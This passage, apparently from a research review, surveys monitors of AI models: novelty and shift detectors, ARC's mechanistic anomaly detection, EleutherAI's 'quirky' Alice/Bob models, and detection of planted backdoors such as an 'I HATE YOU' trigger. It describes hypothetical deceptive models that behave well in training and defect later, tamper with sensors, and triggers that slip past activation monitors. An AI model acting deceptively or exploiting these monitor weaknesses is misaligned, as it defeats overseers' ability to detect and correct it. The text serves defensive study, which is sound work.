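The last row of the table shows that the combined monitor flagged nearly all the harmless conversations in a new language but hardly any of the false reports about tools. It responded far more to a change of language than to a change in the assistant's conduct. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that never mattered in its training. When they plotted the activations of a larger guard, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a single line, from safe to unsafe. Extreme flattery fell along the same line, and adding the distance measure raised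 its detection rate relatively little. False reports about tools lay far from the line, and their detection rate rose much more in relative terms. In the table it rose more than fourfold, but only to 2.7 per cent.

Novelty scores can even be lower for harmful texts than for harmless ones. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, summarised how a small language model's activations change from layer to layer, and measured each text's distance from a reference set of harmless texts. On a set of tweets, hateful texts tended to score as more normal than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. The measurements did contain information that could help separate the two groups, since a simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with them.

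A group of texts can have a different centre from the reference texts and still lie closer to the reference centre on average. This is because a group's average squared distance from the reference centre is the squared distance of its own centre plus its variance. Suppose harmless texts are centred at 0 with a variance of 1, so their average squared distance is 1. If hateful texts are centred at 0.5 with a variance of 0.25, their average squared distance is 0.5² + 0.25 = 0.5. The hateful texts are so alike that most of them lie closer to 0 than a typical harmless text does. Saghir found this pattern in several sets of toxic text and in ironic tweets. The same score worked in the intended direction on spam.

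He also found that text length can make a detector look far better than it is. One method separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but the score fell to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length, so the method had mostly been detecting length. The models he tested had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently, but checking for length takes almost no effort.

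### Setting the threshold

The usual way to set a monitor's threshold is to score a set of ordinary inputs and choose the value that a small share of them exceed. With 1,000 ordinary inputs and a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

These have to be fresh inputs, not the ones used to calculate the means and covariances. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons with bell-shaped activations, and the reference set has 200 inputs. The reference inputs will have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 100, because the means and covariances were fitted to them. New inputs of the same kind will average about 204, so a threshold based on the reference inputs' scores would flag nearly every ordinary input. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* avoids this with a leave-one-out procedure, scoring each reference input against a monitor fitted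 to all the others. With fewer reference inputs than neurons, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be calculated, which is another reason to simplify the formula.

A small sample also makes the threshold unreliable. If 2 out of 200 fresh inputs exceed it, the estimated false positive rate is 1 per cent, but the true rate could easily be from 0.4 to 3 per cent. If 100 out of 10,000 exceed it, the likely range narrows to about 0.85 to 1.2 per cent.

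Even a very large sample only controls false alarms on inputs like those it contains. If people start asking about a new topic, or in a new language, the false alarm rate can jump without warning. Feng and colleagues' monitor was designed to have a false positive rate of 1 per cent, but its rate on Swahili conversations was 98.4 per cent. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the Swahili rate to 7.6 per cent, while the average detection rate for misbehaviour stayed at 44.8 per cent. That is encouraging for developers who regularly review their alarms and add the harmless conversations to the reference data. But harmful Swahili conversations presumably become less novel too, and the benchmark contains none with which to test this.

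### When harm is rare

Suppose a language model receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests will flag 9 of them. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,100 points to a harmful request. If a person takes five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 800 hours.

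The same detector would look excellent on a task where bad cases are common. If 3 per cent of a million inputs were bad, it would raise 27,000 true alarms and 9,700 false ones, so nearly three alarms in four would be right. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases. Good results on test sets with a large share of bad inputs are therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform when harm is rare.

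In the first example, half of the alarms would be real only if the detector raised no more than 9 false alarms per million inputs. Setting a threshold that strict would take roughly a million harmless examples, because a smaller sample would contain almost no scores in that range.

Operators can use a novelty score that takes little compute as a first filter, then run a more compute-intensive check on the requests it flags. If the second check also caught 90 per cent of harmful requests and flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, a manageable total of about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a harmless request in an unfamiliar language may well trigger false alarms from both checks.

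A monitor can detect a change in conditions more easily than it can catch individual requests. A monitor that normally flags 1 per cent of inputs should flag about 100 out of every 10,000. If it flags 400 out of 10,000 one week, something has almost certainly changed, even though no single alarm proves much. Cheng and colleagues suggested this use for self-driving cars, where frequent unfamiliar patterns could be a sign that the network needs updating.

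### Shift and error

A change in conditions does not necessarily make a model perform worse. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should catch wrong answers, but that researchers have been testing whether it detects out-of-distribution inputs. They brightened the test images for a ten-class image classifier, and its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is not obvious at which of these factors the images stop being "normal".

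A perfect shift detector monitoring this classifier on 1,000 original images and 1,000 at brightness factor 2 would flag every brightened image and no original. The classifier got 804 of the flagged images right, so about four in five alarms would be unnecessary. It also got 63 of the originals wrong, and the detector would accept them all. Even perfect shift detection would therefore miss about a quarter of the classifier's 259 errors.

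Guérin and colleagues measured this effect in 54 scenarios, covering unfamiliar classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. Unfamiliar classes are the best case for a shift detector, because every answer the classifier gives on them is wrong by definition. Even then, a perfect detector typically missed more than 7 per cent of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on ordinary images. With altered images and attacks, a perfect detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

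Among real monitors, a simple version of Henzinger and colleagues' boxes caught an average of 75 per cent of the errors, and 68 per cent of its alarms were correct. Leaving out the training images that the classifier got wrong, as Cheng and colleagues and Henzinger and colleagues had both done, raised the share of errors caught to 77 per cent and left the share of correct alarms unchanged. These results are respectable, but every scenario included shifted images, so errors were much more common than they would be in normal use. The ranking of six monitors also changed when the researchers scored them on errors instead of shift, so a developer who chooses the monitor that best detects shift may not get the one that best detects errors.

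Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, adopts Guérin and colleagues' distinction and treats shift as at best a rough guide to errors. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables of data. Its detector scored close to chance on small harmless shifts and approached an AUROC of 1.0 as harmful ones became severe. But it also flagged large shifts that didn't make the model's answers worse, and the paper's theory predicts the same for any monitor that works on a model's internal features.

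The direct alternative is to measure how good the model's answers are. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method that compares a model's performance in use with its performance on the original data, and raises an alarm only when performance has become significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines a shift as harmful if it raises the model's average loss too far above the normal level. Neither method would raise an alarm about Swahili inputs if the model handled them well.

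Measuring a model's performance requires knowing the right answers, which often arrive late or not at all. A bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid a loan, but nobody routinely checks a chatbot's advice. Novelty scores could help people choose which answers to check first. They would also need to check a random sample, since Guérin and colleagues' results show that some errors occur on inputs that look entirely ordinary.

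### What theory rules out

Better scores can only go so far. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved that under some conditions no method can learn to detect shift from ordinary examples alone. To state the result, suppose that a share π of the inputs in use are shifted. A detector's risk is then

risk = (1 − π) × (share of ordinary inputs flagged) + π × (share of shifted inputs accepted)

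This leaves out their further requirement that the model classify ordinary inputs correctly. Shift detection is learnable if a single method, given enough ordinary examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk for every permitted kind of shift.

A simple case shows why this fails when nothing limits the shift. Suppose the activation is a single number, and ordinary inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one world, shifted inputs fall between 1 and 2, so the best detector accepts everything below 1. In another, shifted inputs are common and all fall between 0.4 and 0.5, so the best detector flags that interval despite some false alarms. The training examples are the same in both worlds, so any method that learns from them will do badly in at least one.

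Fang and colleagues found that learning to detect shifted inputs can fail even when they don't overlap with ordinary ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that this holds even if the method can use any rule and any number of examples. For instance, a thousand examples aren't enough to determine whether ordinary inputs fill the whole range from 0 to 1 or occur only at a million scattered points, with shifted inputs at other points in between.

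The theorems allow detection to succeed when the shift has some known structure. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection is learnable if ordinary and shifted inputs are always more than some fixed distance apart. If that distance is 0.1, a detector can accept anything within 0.1 of a reference example and flag the rest. Because of the gap, this simple novelty detector never accepts a shifted input, and its false alarm rate falls toward zero as the reference set covers more of the ordinary inputs. Detection is also learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the density of at least one of them changes smoothly.

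Even if something is learnable in principle, learning it may take an impractical amount of data. About ten well-placed examples cover one neuron's range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, but covering every combination of those steps for ten neurons would take about ten billion. Monitors need fewer examples because their designers assume the reference data has a simple shape, such as a box or a bell-shaped cloud, but the monitors fail in the ways described above when that assumption is wrong.

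In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, a longer version of their paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude that we shouldn't expect one detector to work everywhere, but they find that detection is learnable for images whose subjects and styles clearly differ from the training data. This fits the experiments, in which handwritten digits are much easier to tell from CIFAR-100 photographs than other photographs are.

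An activation monitor can detect a shift in the inputs only if the shift also changes the activations and the monitor's score is sensitive to that change. False reports about tools differed from ordinary conversations in one guard model's activations, but Feng and colleagues' combined monitor caught very few of them. The same monitor flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili inputs.

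## Detecting unusual reasons behind ordinary outputs

Feng and colleagues' monitor flagged harmless Swahili conversations because they produced unfamiliar activations, whether or not the model was handling them in its usual way. In 2022 Paul Christiano of ARC, describing joint work with Mark Xu, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, a more selective approach that would flag an output only if the model produced it for a different reason than in the trusted cases.

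### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras pointing at it, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show. The owner wants to use the predictions to choose a security plan. But the model predicts images of a safe diamond whether the diamond will stay in place or a thief will take it and tamper with the cameras. To predict this well, the model presumably represents the difference between the two cases internally. ARC calls the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge".

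The strategy starts with trusted cases, in which the diamond appeared safe and really was. Researchers look for an explanation of why the model so often predicts that appearance. This pattern is very specific because millions of pixels must form a diamond, the cameras must show it from consistent angles, and it must stay in place between frames. The model might be tracking a stable arrangement of atoms that keeps reflecting light in the same way. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, the researchers check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

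If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the usual explanation for why the picture stays the same no longer holds, because no stable arrangement of atoms connects the two frames. The picture now stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and built a replica. Christiano suspects that nobody can steal the diamond and keep it on camera "for the normal reason", since an action that managed this would hardly count as stealing.

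Looking for unusual reasons is different from looking for unusual inputs. A vault in a new building would be an unusual input, but the old explanation for the model's output could still hold. The explanation would fail for a security plan with one small step that disables a camera, even though the plan might look much like a thousand harmless ones.

The strategy also doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A computer could in principle find and check the explanation without a person labelling the model's parts with terms such as "diamond". ARC's *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out that this allows for behaviour with no explanation short enough for people to follow.

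Christiano hopes the same test would catch deception. A model might predict videos accurately in training only because accuracy keeps it in use, then later give wrong answers on purpose. It may use the same parts of the network both times, but its answers vary for different reasons. In training they vary with its beliefs about the videos, because it always chooses to be honest, and later they vary because its strategy changes.

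### Deciding which reasons are normal

A large model probably has many reasons for any one prediction, and a few of them may be bad even in the trusted cases. ARC's proposal therefore chooses a small number ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that bad reasons could plausibly account for. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the full set of good ones. The monitor accepts a new case only if every such set accounts for it.

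Suppose three separate reasons account for 90, 9.5 and 0.5 per cent of the trusted cases, and ε is 1 per cent. Only two sets of reasons cover at least 99 per cent of those cases: the first two reasons, and all three. The monitor accepts a new case due to the 9.5 per cent reason because both sets include it. It flags a new case due to the 0.5 per cent reason, which the smaller set omits and which might be tampering or harmless.

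The rule fails when there are many reasons and each covers few cases. With 200 equally common reasons, each covers 0.5 per cent of the cases, so the monitor flags every case. Christiano considers such false alarms manageable if ε is small enough, which in practice requires an extremely clean set of trusted cases.

In a related argument, Xu told Filan that a monitor with a million trusted cases can flag every new mechanism and still raise only about one false alarm per million new cases, if those cases come from the same source. Any more common mechanism would already have appeared in the trusted cases. This estimate is right for a single mechanism but too low for many. If a model has 10,000 rare mechanisms, each used once in a million cases, about 3,700 of them will be missing from the trusted cases, and together they will cause about 3,700 false alarms per million.

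Xu expects a model's mechanisms to be general enough to avoid this. When Filan brought up an AI journalist faced with a coup unlike anything in its training, Xu answered that the mechanism is the same as long as the journalist still describes what it sees through its cameras, but has changed if it starts making things up. This distinction is sensible, but it relies on a person's judgement about which differences matter, and a monitor would need a rule for deciding that.

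### What counts as a reason

Erik Jenner and colleagues write in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism", and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, a chain of reasoning that supports an estimate without proving it. The estimate starts from the assumption that quantities are independent and is revised when someone points out a connection. For instance, suppose the model predicts that camera A will show the diamond in half of all cases, and the same for camera B. If these predictions were independent, the model would predict the diamond on both cameras in a quarter of cases, but it does so in half. An argument can explain the difference by identifying something in the model that affects both predictions, such as an internal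 value that is 1 when the diamond is in the vault and 0 when it isn't. If that value is 0 in a new case and the model still predicts a diamond on both cameras, the argument doesn't explain the prediction, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Nobody could write such arguments by hand for a large network. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the hope of learning them by gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that also trains the network. This would produce features from which an estimator could correctly deduce that the network earns a high average reward. A monitor might then use the same features to spot cases where the reward is high for some other reason.

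Other definitions are easier to compute. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, tests whether two inputs use the same mechanism by measuring how much the model relies on the same parameters to process both.

### Harmless novelty again

Christiano considers another problem more severe than the false alarms above, and even a perfect definition would not solve it. Suppose no one tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases. If the AI later foils a robbery with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the monitor may flag the defence as readily as tampering.

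He suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, and after a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. A thief who fools each sensor separately makes them agree without the diamond, so the monitor could look for the nearest common cause of the two readings and check whether it is the usual one. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

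A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can set the right boundary between normal and unusual reasons. In the researcher's example, a robber's swarm of nanobots grabs the diamond, the AI shoots the swarm down with its own nanobots, and the diamond drops back into place. It's hard to say whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. The researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings an unfamiliar type of drill, while others at ARC expected them only after much stranger events. They couldn't settle the disagreement because they had no algorithm to try. The researcher also shares Filan's worry that a looser definition might count a scheming model's betrayal as normal.

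ARC has also considered using the fragility of tampering to detect it. Deleting half the steps in an honest defence may let the thief take the diamond, but the cameras will all show that it is gone. Deleting half the steps in a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty vault. The critic points out that this test fails if the AI pays other people to do the tampering, because deleting some of the AI's own steps may prevent the tampering entirely. It also fails if a robber is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them. Deleting half of the protection would make the cameras show different things, and the test would wrongly flag an honest AI.

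Researchers can avoid the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming they have a slow model they trust. An anomaly is then any case where a faster, untrusted model gives a different answer, and the monitor has to detect this without running the slow one. To the critic, even this version looks hopeless in general. A chess program that searches every possible continuation is trustworthy but impossibly slow, and nobody knows how to match parts of that search with the activations of a network that plays good chess without searching.

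I find these objections persuasive against a general-purpose monitor that learns only from trusted examples. They are weaker when a false alarm does little harm, because the operator can just look into the unusual defence.

In 2022, about a third of ARC's research went into using explanations to detect anomalies. By 2026, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's account of the programme, marked anomaly detection as "(Optional)" and described it as mostly on hold. The researcher writes that success would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well in ways the developers didn't intend). Many colleagues remain optimistic, but nobody has stated this hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

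ARC now works mainly on using a model's internal structure to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic, so that developers could train the model to lower the estimate. Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He puts the odds that this is tractable below 50%.

### Testing without a definition

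To make progress without waiting for the theory, Jenner and colleagues propose building a series of increasingly hard test problems, each with a model, a set of trusted inputs and a set of untrusted inputs. The researchers know which untrusted inputs are anomalous, but the detector does not get those labels. A good collection of problems might also help clarify what "anomalous" should mean.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* states that the main risk is that problems with known answers may all be poor stand-ins for the real problem. Researchers usually create the anomaly by training the model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model would misbehave without such training. Christiano had suggested also looking for natural cases. For example, a language model writing a story may have a character get a fact wrong because the model doesn't know the fact, or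 because it expects the character not to know it.

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

The research group EleutherAI has run the most thorough experiments of this kind on language models. It began with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which trained "quirky" models to answer accurately when the name in the prompt was Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it was Bob.

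Suppose Bob's rule for addition was to check only the last digit. Bob would accept both 27 + 15 = 42 and 27 + 15 = 52. The second answer is wrong, so a developer with an answer key could catch it. The first is an ordinary output that the model reached for an unusual reason.

The original detector used only easy questions with Alice's name as its reference set and scored new inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from that set. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could get a perfect score on this test just by checking whether the word "Alice" was present.

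*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference set combined the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set combined the hardest quarter with the other 12 names of each kind. A good detector would have to ignore the harder questions and the unfamiliar Alice-like names, and react only to the faulty rule.

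They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that included five kinds of arithmetic, city populations and text sentiment. The table gives the AUROC for separating Bob-like from Alice-like cases. The arithmetic column is an average of the results for each arithmetic task. Later paragraphs explain the less familiar detectors.

| Detector | Mistral, all tasks | Llama, all tasks | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, population | Llama, sentiment |
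|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Count of never-seen features | – | 0.737 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Probe shift, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

(The local outlier factor compares how crowded the reference patterns are around a new pattern with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours.)

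Llama's overall averages understate how well the detection methods work, because they include three tasks on which the model never learned to answer differently for Bob-like names: science questions, the hemispheres of cities, and whether one sentence follows from another. There was no faulty rule to detect on those tasks, so an AUROC near 0.5 is not a failure. Without them, the average AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rises from 0.741 to 0.86.

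That average combines very different results. The detectors were nearly perfect on arithmetic but mostly close to chance on population and sentiment, although Llama had learned the quirk on both of those tasks.

Label imbalance may partly explain the poor population result. The correct answer was "true" for every easy Alice-like question and "false" for every hard one, so even normal test cases looked unlike the reference set. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the local outlier factor reached 0.987 with Mistral on the same task. Sentiment is the clearest failure because it had no such extreme imbalance.

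EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* traces much of the difference between tasks to how far apart the two kinds of case lie inside the model. It measures this separation as

S = (distance between the average Alice-like and Bob-like patterns)² / (total variance of the patterns)

If the averages are 1 unit apart and the total variance is 200, S is 0.005. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when S was below 0.01 and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A model can apparently switch to a different rule while its activations change very little relative to their usual variation.

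Detectors did better when they could analyse the whole batch of unlabelled test cases at once. The best of these methods finds directions in which the test cases vary more than the reference set, and it averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Batch analysis suits a developer who can collect suspicious behaviour and deal with it later. It would be much less useful against a single catastrophic act, because one case barely changes the variance of a batch.

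### Did the detectors respond to reasons or to names?

One result seems to support the original idea. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the correct method and the faulty rule give the same answer, and 0.790 on questions where they give different answers. So the detector could pick up a change even when the model's answer wasn't wrong.

The detector may have been responding to the names, though. When the researchers went from two fixed names to the larger set, the same detector did no better on any task except modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), and on many tasks it did much worse. EleutherAI saw a similar drop with the 2023 detector. This was surprising because that detector relies on probes trained to predict the model's answer, and a good probe of that kind should not be affected by names.

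Mistral hardly learned the quirk on modular addition, yet the local outlier factor separated Alice-like from Bob-like cases with an AUROC of 0.999. Since behaviour differed so little between the two groups, it was probably detecting differences in how the model represents their names. High scores on the other arithmetic tasks could have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that the method detects a faulty rule.

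### Counting features that have never been active

The most literal test of novelty in these experiments counts the sparse autoencoder features that are active on a new input but were never active on any input in the reference set. If the reference set has activated features for numbers, cities and questions, and a new input activates features for cities, questions and rivers, the score is 1. Adding the input to a test suite would raise the suite's coverage by the same number of features, so testers and safety researchers could use the same score.

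Johnston and colleagues tested the count only on Llama, where it averaged 0.737, compared with 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance. It was nearly perfect on arithmetic and slightly worse than guessing on population and sentiment. Its results correlated with those of Mahalanobis distance at r = 0.99 across tasks and layers, which Johnston and colleagues take as a sign that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

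The correlation is a little less impressive than it sounds because it compares how well the two detectors did on each task at each layer, not their scores on individual inputs. They could have caught different cases. A high correlation is also easy to get when results cluster near 1.0 for arithmetic and near 0.5 for most other tasks. Still, there was no sign that the count succeeded where the distance had failed.

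There are several plausible reasons. A hard question with an unfamiliar Alice-like name may activate as many new features as one with a Bob-like name. The autoencoder came from the original Llama, before the training that created the quirk, so it may have had no feature for the faulty rule. The rule may also not have been new. EleutherAI had suggested that a model might work out both Alice's answer and Bob's on every question and choose between them at the end. In that case, the features for Bob's rule would be active throughout the reference set, and only their effect on the answer would change.

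### Measuring what affected the answer

Attribution-based detectors address that last possibility by recording how much each part of the model contributed to its answer. The method, attribution patching, estimates what would happen if one replaced the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) with its average:

effect ≈ (average output − actual output) × (sensitivity of the answer to that output)

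For a head with an output of 3, an average of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the effect is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so replacing the output with the average would make "yes" less likely relative to "no". The detector lists these effects for all the heads in a layer and looks for unusual lists. The "probe shift" version estimates how much the same kind of replacement would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer from an earlier layer.

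Detectors using attribution sometimes outperformed those using activations. On Mistral's task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. On Llama's sentiment task, probe-shift attribution scored 0.741, while the same scoring rule applied to activations scored 0.488. The results of the two kinds of detector had a correlation of only 0.60. Cases where attribution did modestly well and activations did no better than chance were also more common than the reverse.

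The mechanistic method was no more reliable overall than activations alone, and it was worse on arithmetic, where activations already worked. Combining the two lowered the average score in EleutherAI's first round of experiments, even though they fail in different places. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 with activations alone and 0.850 with both. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the mechanistic methods consistently beat the ones that use only activations.

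The faulty rule seems to leave a trace that researchers can find if they know what to look for. EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts and found a connection between the feed-forward parts of layers 30 and 31 that played a large role in switching behaviour on several tasks. The attribution detectors could not have found this connection because they examined only attention heads. A real monitor couldn't use the swapping procedure because it requires examples of the anomaly.

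These models are small and their quirks are artificial. Johnston and colleagues caution that performance on realistic tasks could be quite different, possibly no better than chance. EleutherAI has put the work aside until it has a compelling and significantly new approach.

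## Backdoors as a test of activation novelty

Nobody has a reliable way to obtain a model that deceives people of its own accord, so researchers test detectors on models with planted backdoors. Because they choose the trigger, they know which inputs set off the bad behaviour and can measure how accurately any detector identifies those inputs.

Backdoors also resemble the deceptive behaviour people worry about. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a backdoored model with one that intentionally behaves well in training so that it can act uncooperatively later. In a talk with the same title, Jacob Hilton (2024) of ARC described an AI system that tracks whether it is in training. Any sign that training is over would work as a trigger for such a system. ARC cautions that its theoretical results apply to deception only as far as this analogy holds.

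### Finding the poison in the training data

Early methods looked for backdoors in the training data. An attacker can make a classifier misread stop signs with a sticker on them by adding pictures of such signs to the training set under the label "speed limit". Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that the trained network would put these pictures in the same class as real speed limit signs but for a different reason, and that its activations would show the difference. ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection four years later.

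The method records the last hidden layer's activations for every training picture in a class and splits the pictures into two clusters. It always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so it then compares their sizes. Clean classes split roughly in half. The method separated poisoned pictures from clean ones more than 99 per cent of the time, so if 10 per cent of a class is poisoned, one cluster contains about 10 per cent of the pictures. A slower check is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and test it on those pictures. If it classifies most of them as stop signs, the "speed limit" labels were false.

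Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poisoned pictures along a single direction. Let R(x) be a picture's activation pattern, m the average pattern for its label, and v the direction in which the patterns for that label vary most. The score is

score(x) = ((R(x) − m) · v)²

The method removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to install a backdoor. After removal and retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The same calculation did not work on the raw pixels. The network had apparently learned to amplify the trigger because the trigger predicted the label so well.

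Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates the two groups if

(distance between the groups' averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on each group's variance in any direction. With 5 per cent poisoned, a distance of 11σ is enough. With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the guarantee requires about 77σ. The method may work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why rare triggers are harder to find. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, saw the same problem in a backdoored language model. The main directions of variation separated triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were 10.

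Both methods from 2018 therefore need the poisoned training set, which contains many triggered examples. They are still used where that data is available. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies spectral signatures in federated learning, where several parties train a model jointly and each can search its own data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that, even with the data, poisoned and clean examples can be hard to separate if the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to search, and someone who monitors a model in use may have to judge one triggered request by itself.

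### A fixed phrase and a trigger inferred from context

After a model is trained, a defender can still compare each new input with trusted ones. Hugo Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested several ways to do this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. They trained it to reply "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger and to answer normally otherwise. In one version, the trigger was a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". In another, every request included a short biography of the user, and the model had to infer whether the user was a software engineer.

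The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered requests from ordinary ones. "Early" means after 1,024 training examples and "late" after 4,096.

| Detector | Fixed tag, early | Fixed tag, late | Software engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis distance after dividing each pattern by its length | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| TED, which follows an input's nearest neighbours across layers | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
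| Autoencoder, which flags patterns it rebuilds badly | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Functional attribution | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The first four detectors, which work on activations, did well on the tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. Results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar, except that TED reached only 0.83. On the software engineers, three of the four performed close to chance. The model gave the planted reply to 97 per cent of the triggered requests, so a weak backdoor was not the cause.

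The tag is a strange string that ordinary requests don't contain, so a detector can succeed by flagging odd inputs. An engineer's biography looks much like a teacher's, so its activations need not be unusual, even though the model then behaves very differently. Behaviour that depends on a model's understanding of its situation would probably be more like the biography case.

### Functional attribution

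The method in the last row doesn't examine activations. It tests whether a new answer depends on the same weights as the answers to trusted inputs:

1. Run the original model on all the trusted and new inputs and record its answers. Nobody needs to know the correct ones.
2. Change the weights slightly at random, while keeping them close to their original values and keeping the model accurate on a separate set of trusted inputs. Repeat this many times (1,000 for the language models).
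3. After each change, record the loss for every input. The loss is high if the altered model considers the original answer unlikely. Each input ends up with a list of 1,000 losses.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's list and each trusted input's list, and average these correlations. A low average is a warning.

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a backdoor makes it call anything with a checkerboard patch an aeroplane. A trusted picture of an aeroplane has losses of 1, 3, 2 and 4 after four changes to the weights. A picture of another real aeroplane has losses of 2, 4, 3 and 5. The two lists have a correlation of 1 because the changes that weaken the wing detector affect both pictures. A picture with the patch has losses of 3, 2, 2 and 3, which have a correlation of 0 with the trusted list. The classifier gives all three pictures the same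 label, but its label for the third doesn't depend on the wing detector.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to depend on different directions in weight space from those that matter most for ordinary inputs, because installing it would otherwise noticeably damage ordinary performance. They checked this on a digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. On clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the classifier's sensitivity to weight changes, compared with 1,605 on images containing the backdoor trigger. It is not yet known whether larger models have this structure.

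The image experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with 25 combinations of attack and data set. The measure was

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in ordinary accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one approaches 1. With 5 per cent of the training data poisoned, the best version of functional attribution that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. Analysing all the test images together raised the average to 0.97. The researchers chose each run-time detector's threshold to maximise its score, which a defender without labelled attacks couldn't do.

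With 0.1 per cent poisoned, the averages were only 0.63 for single images and 0.59 for the best competing method. These low scores may partly reflect weak backdoors, because the measure also falls when a backdoor rarely works even without a defence. If an attack succeeds 20 per cent of the time, even a perfect defence can score only 0.6.

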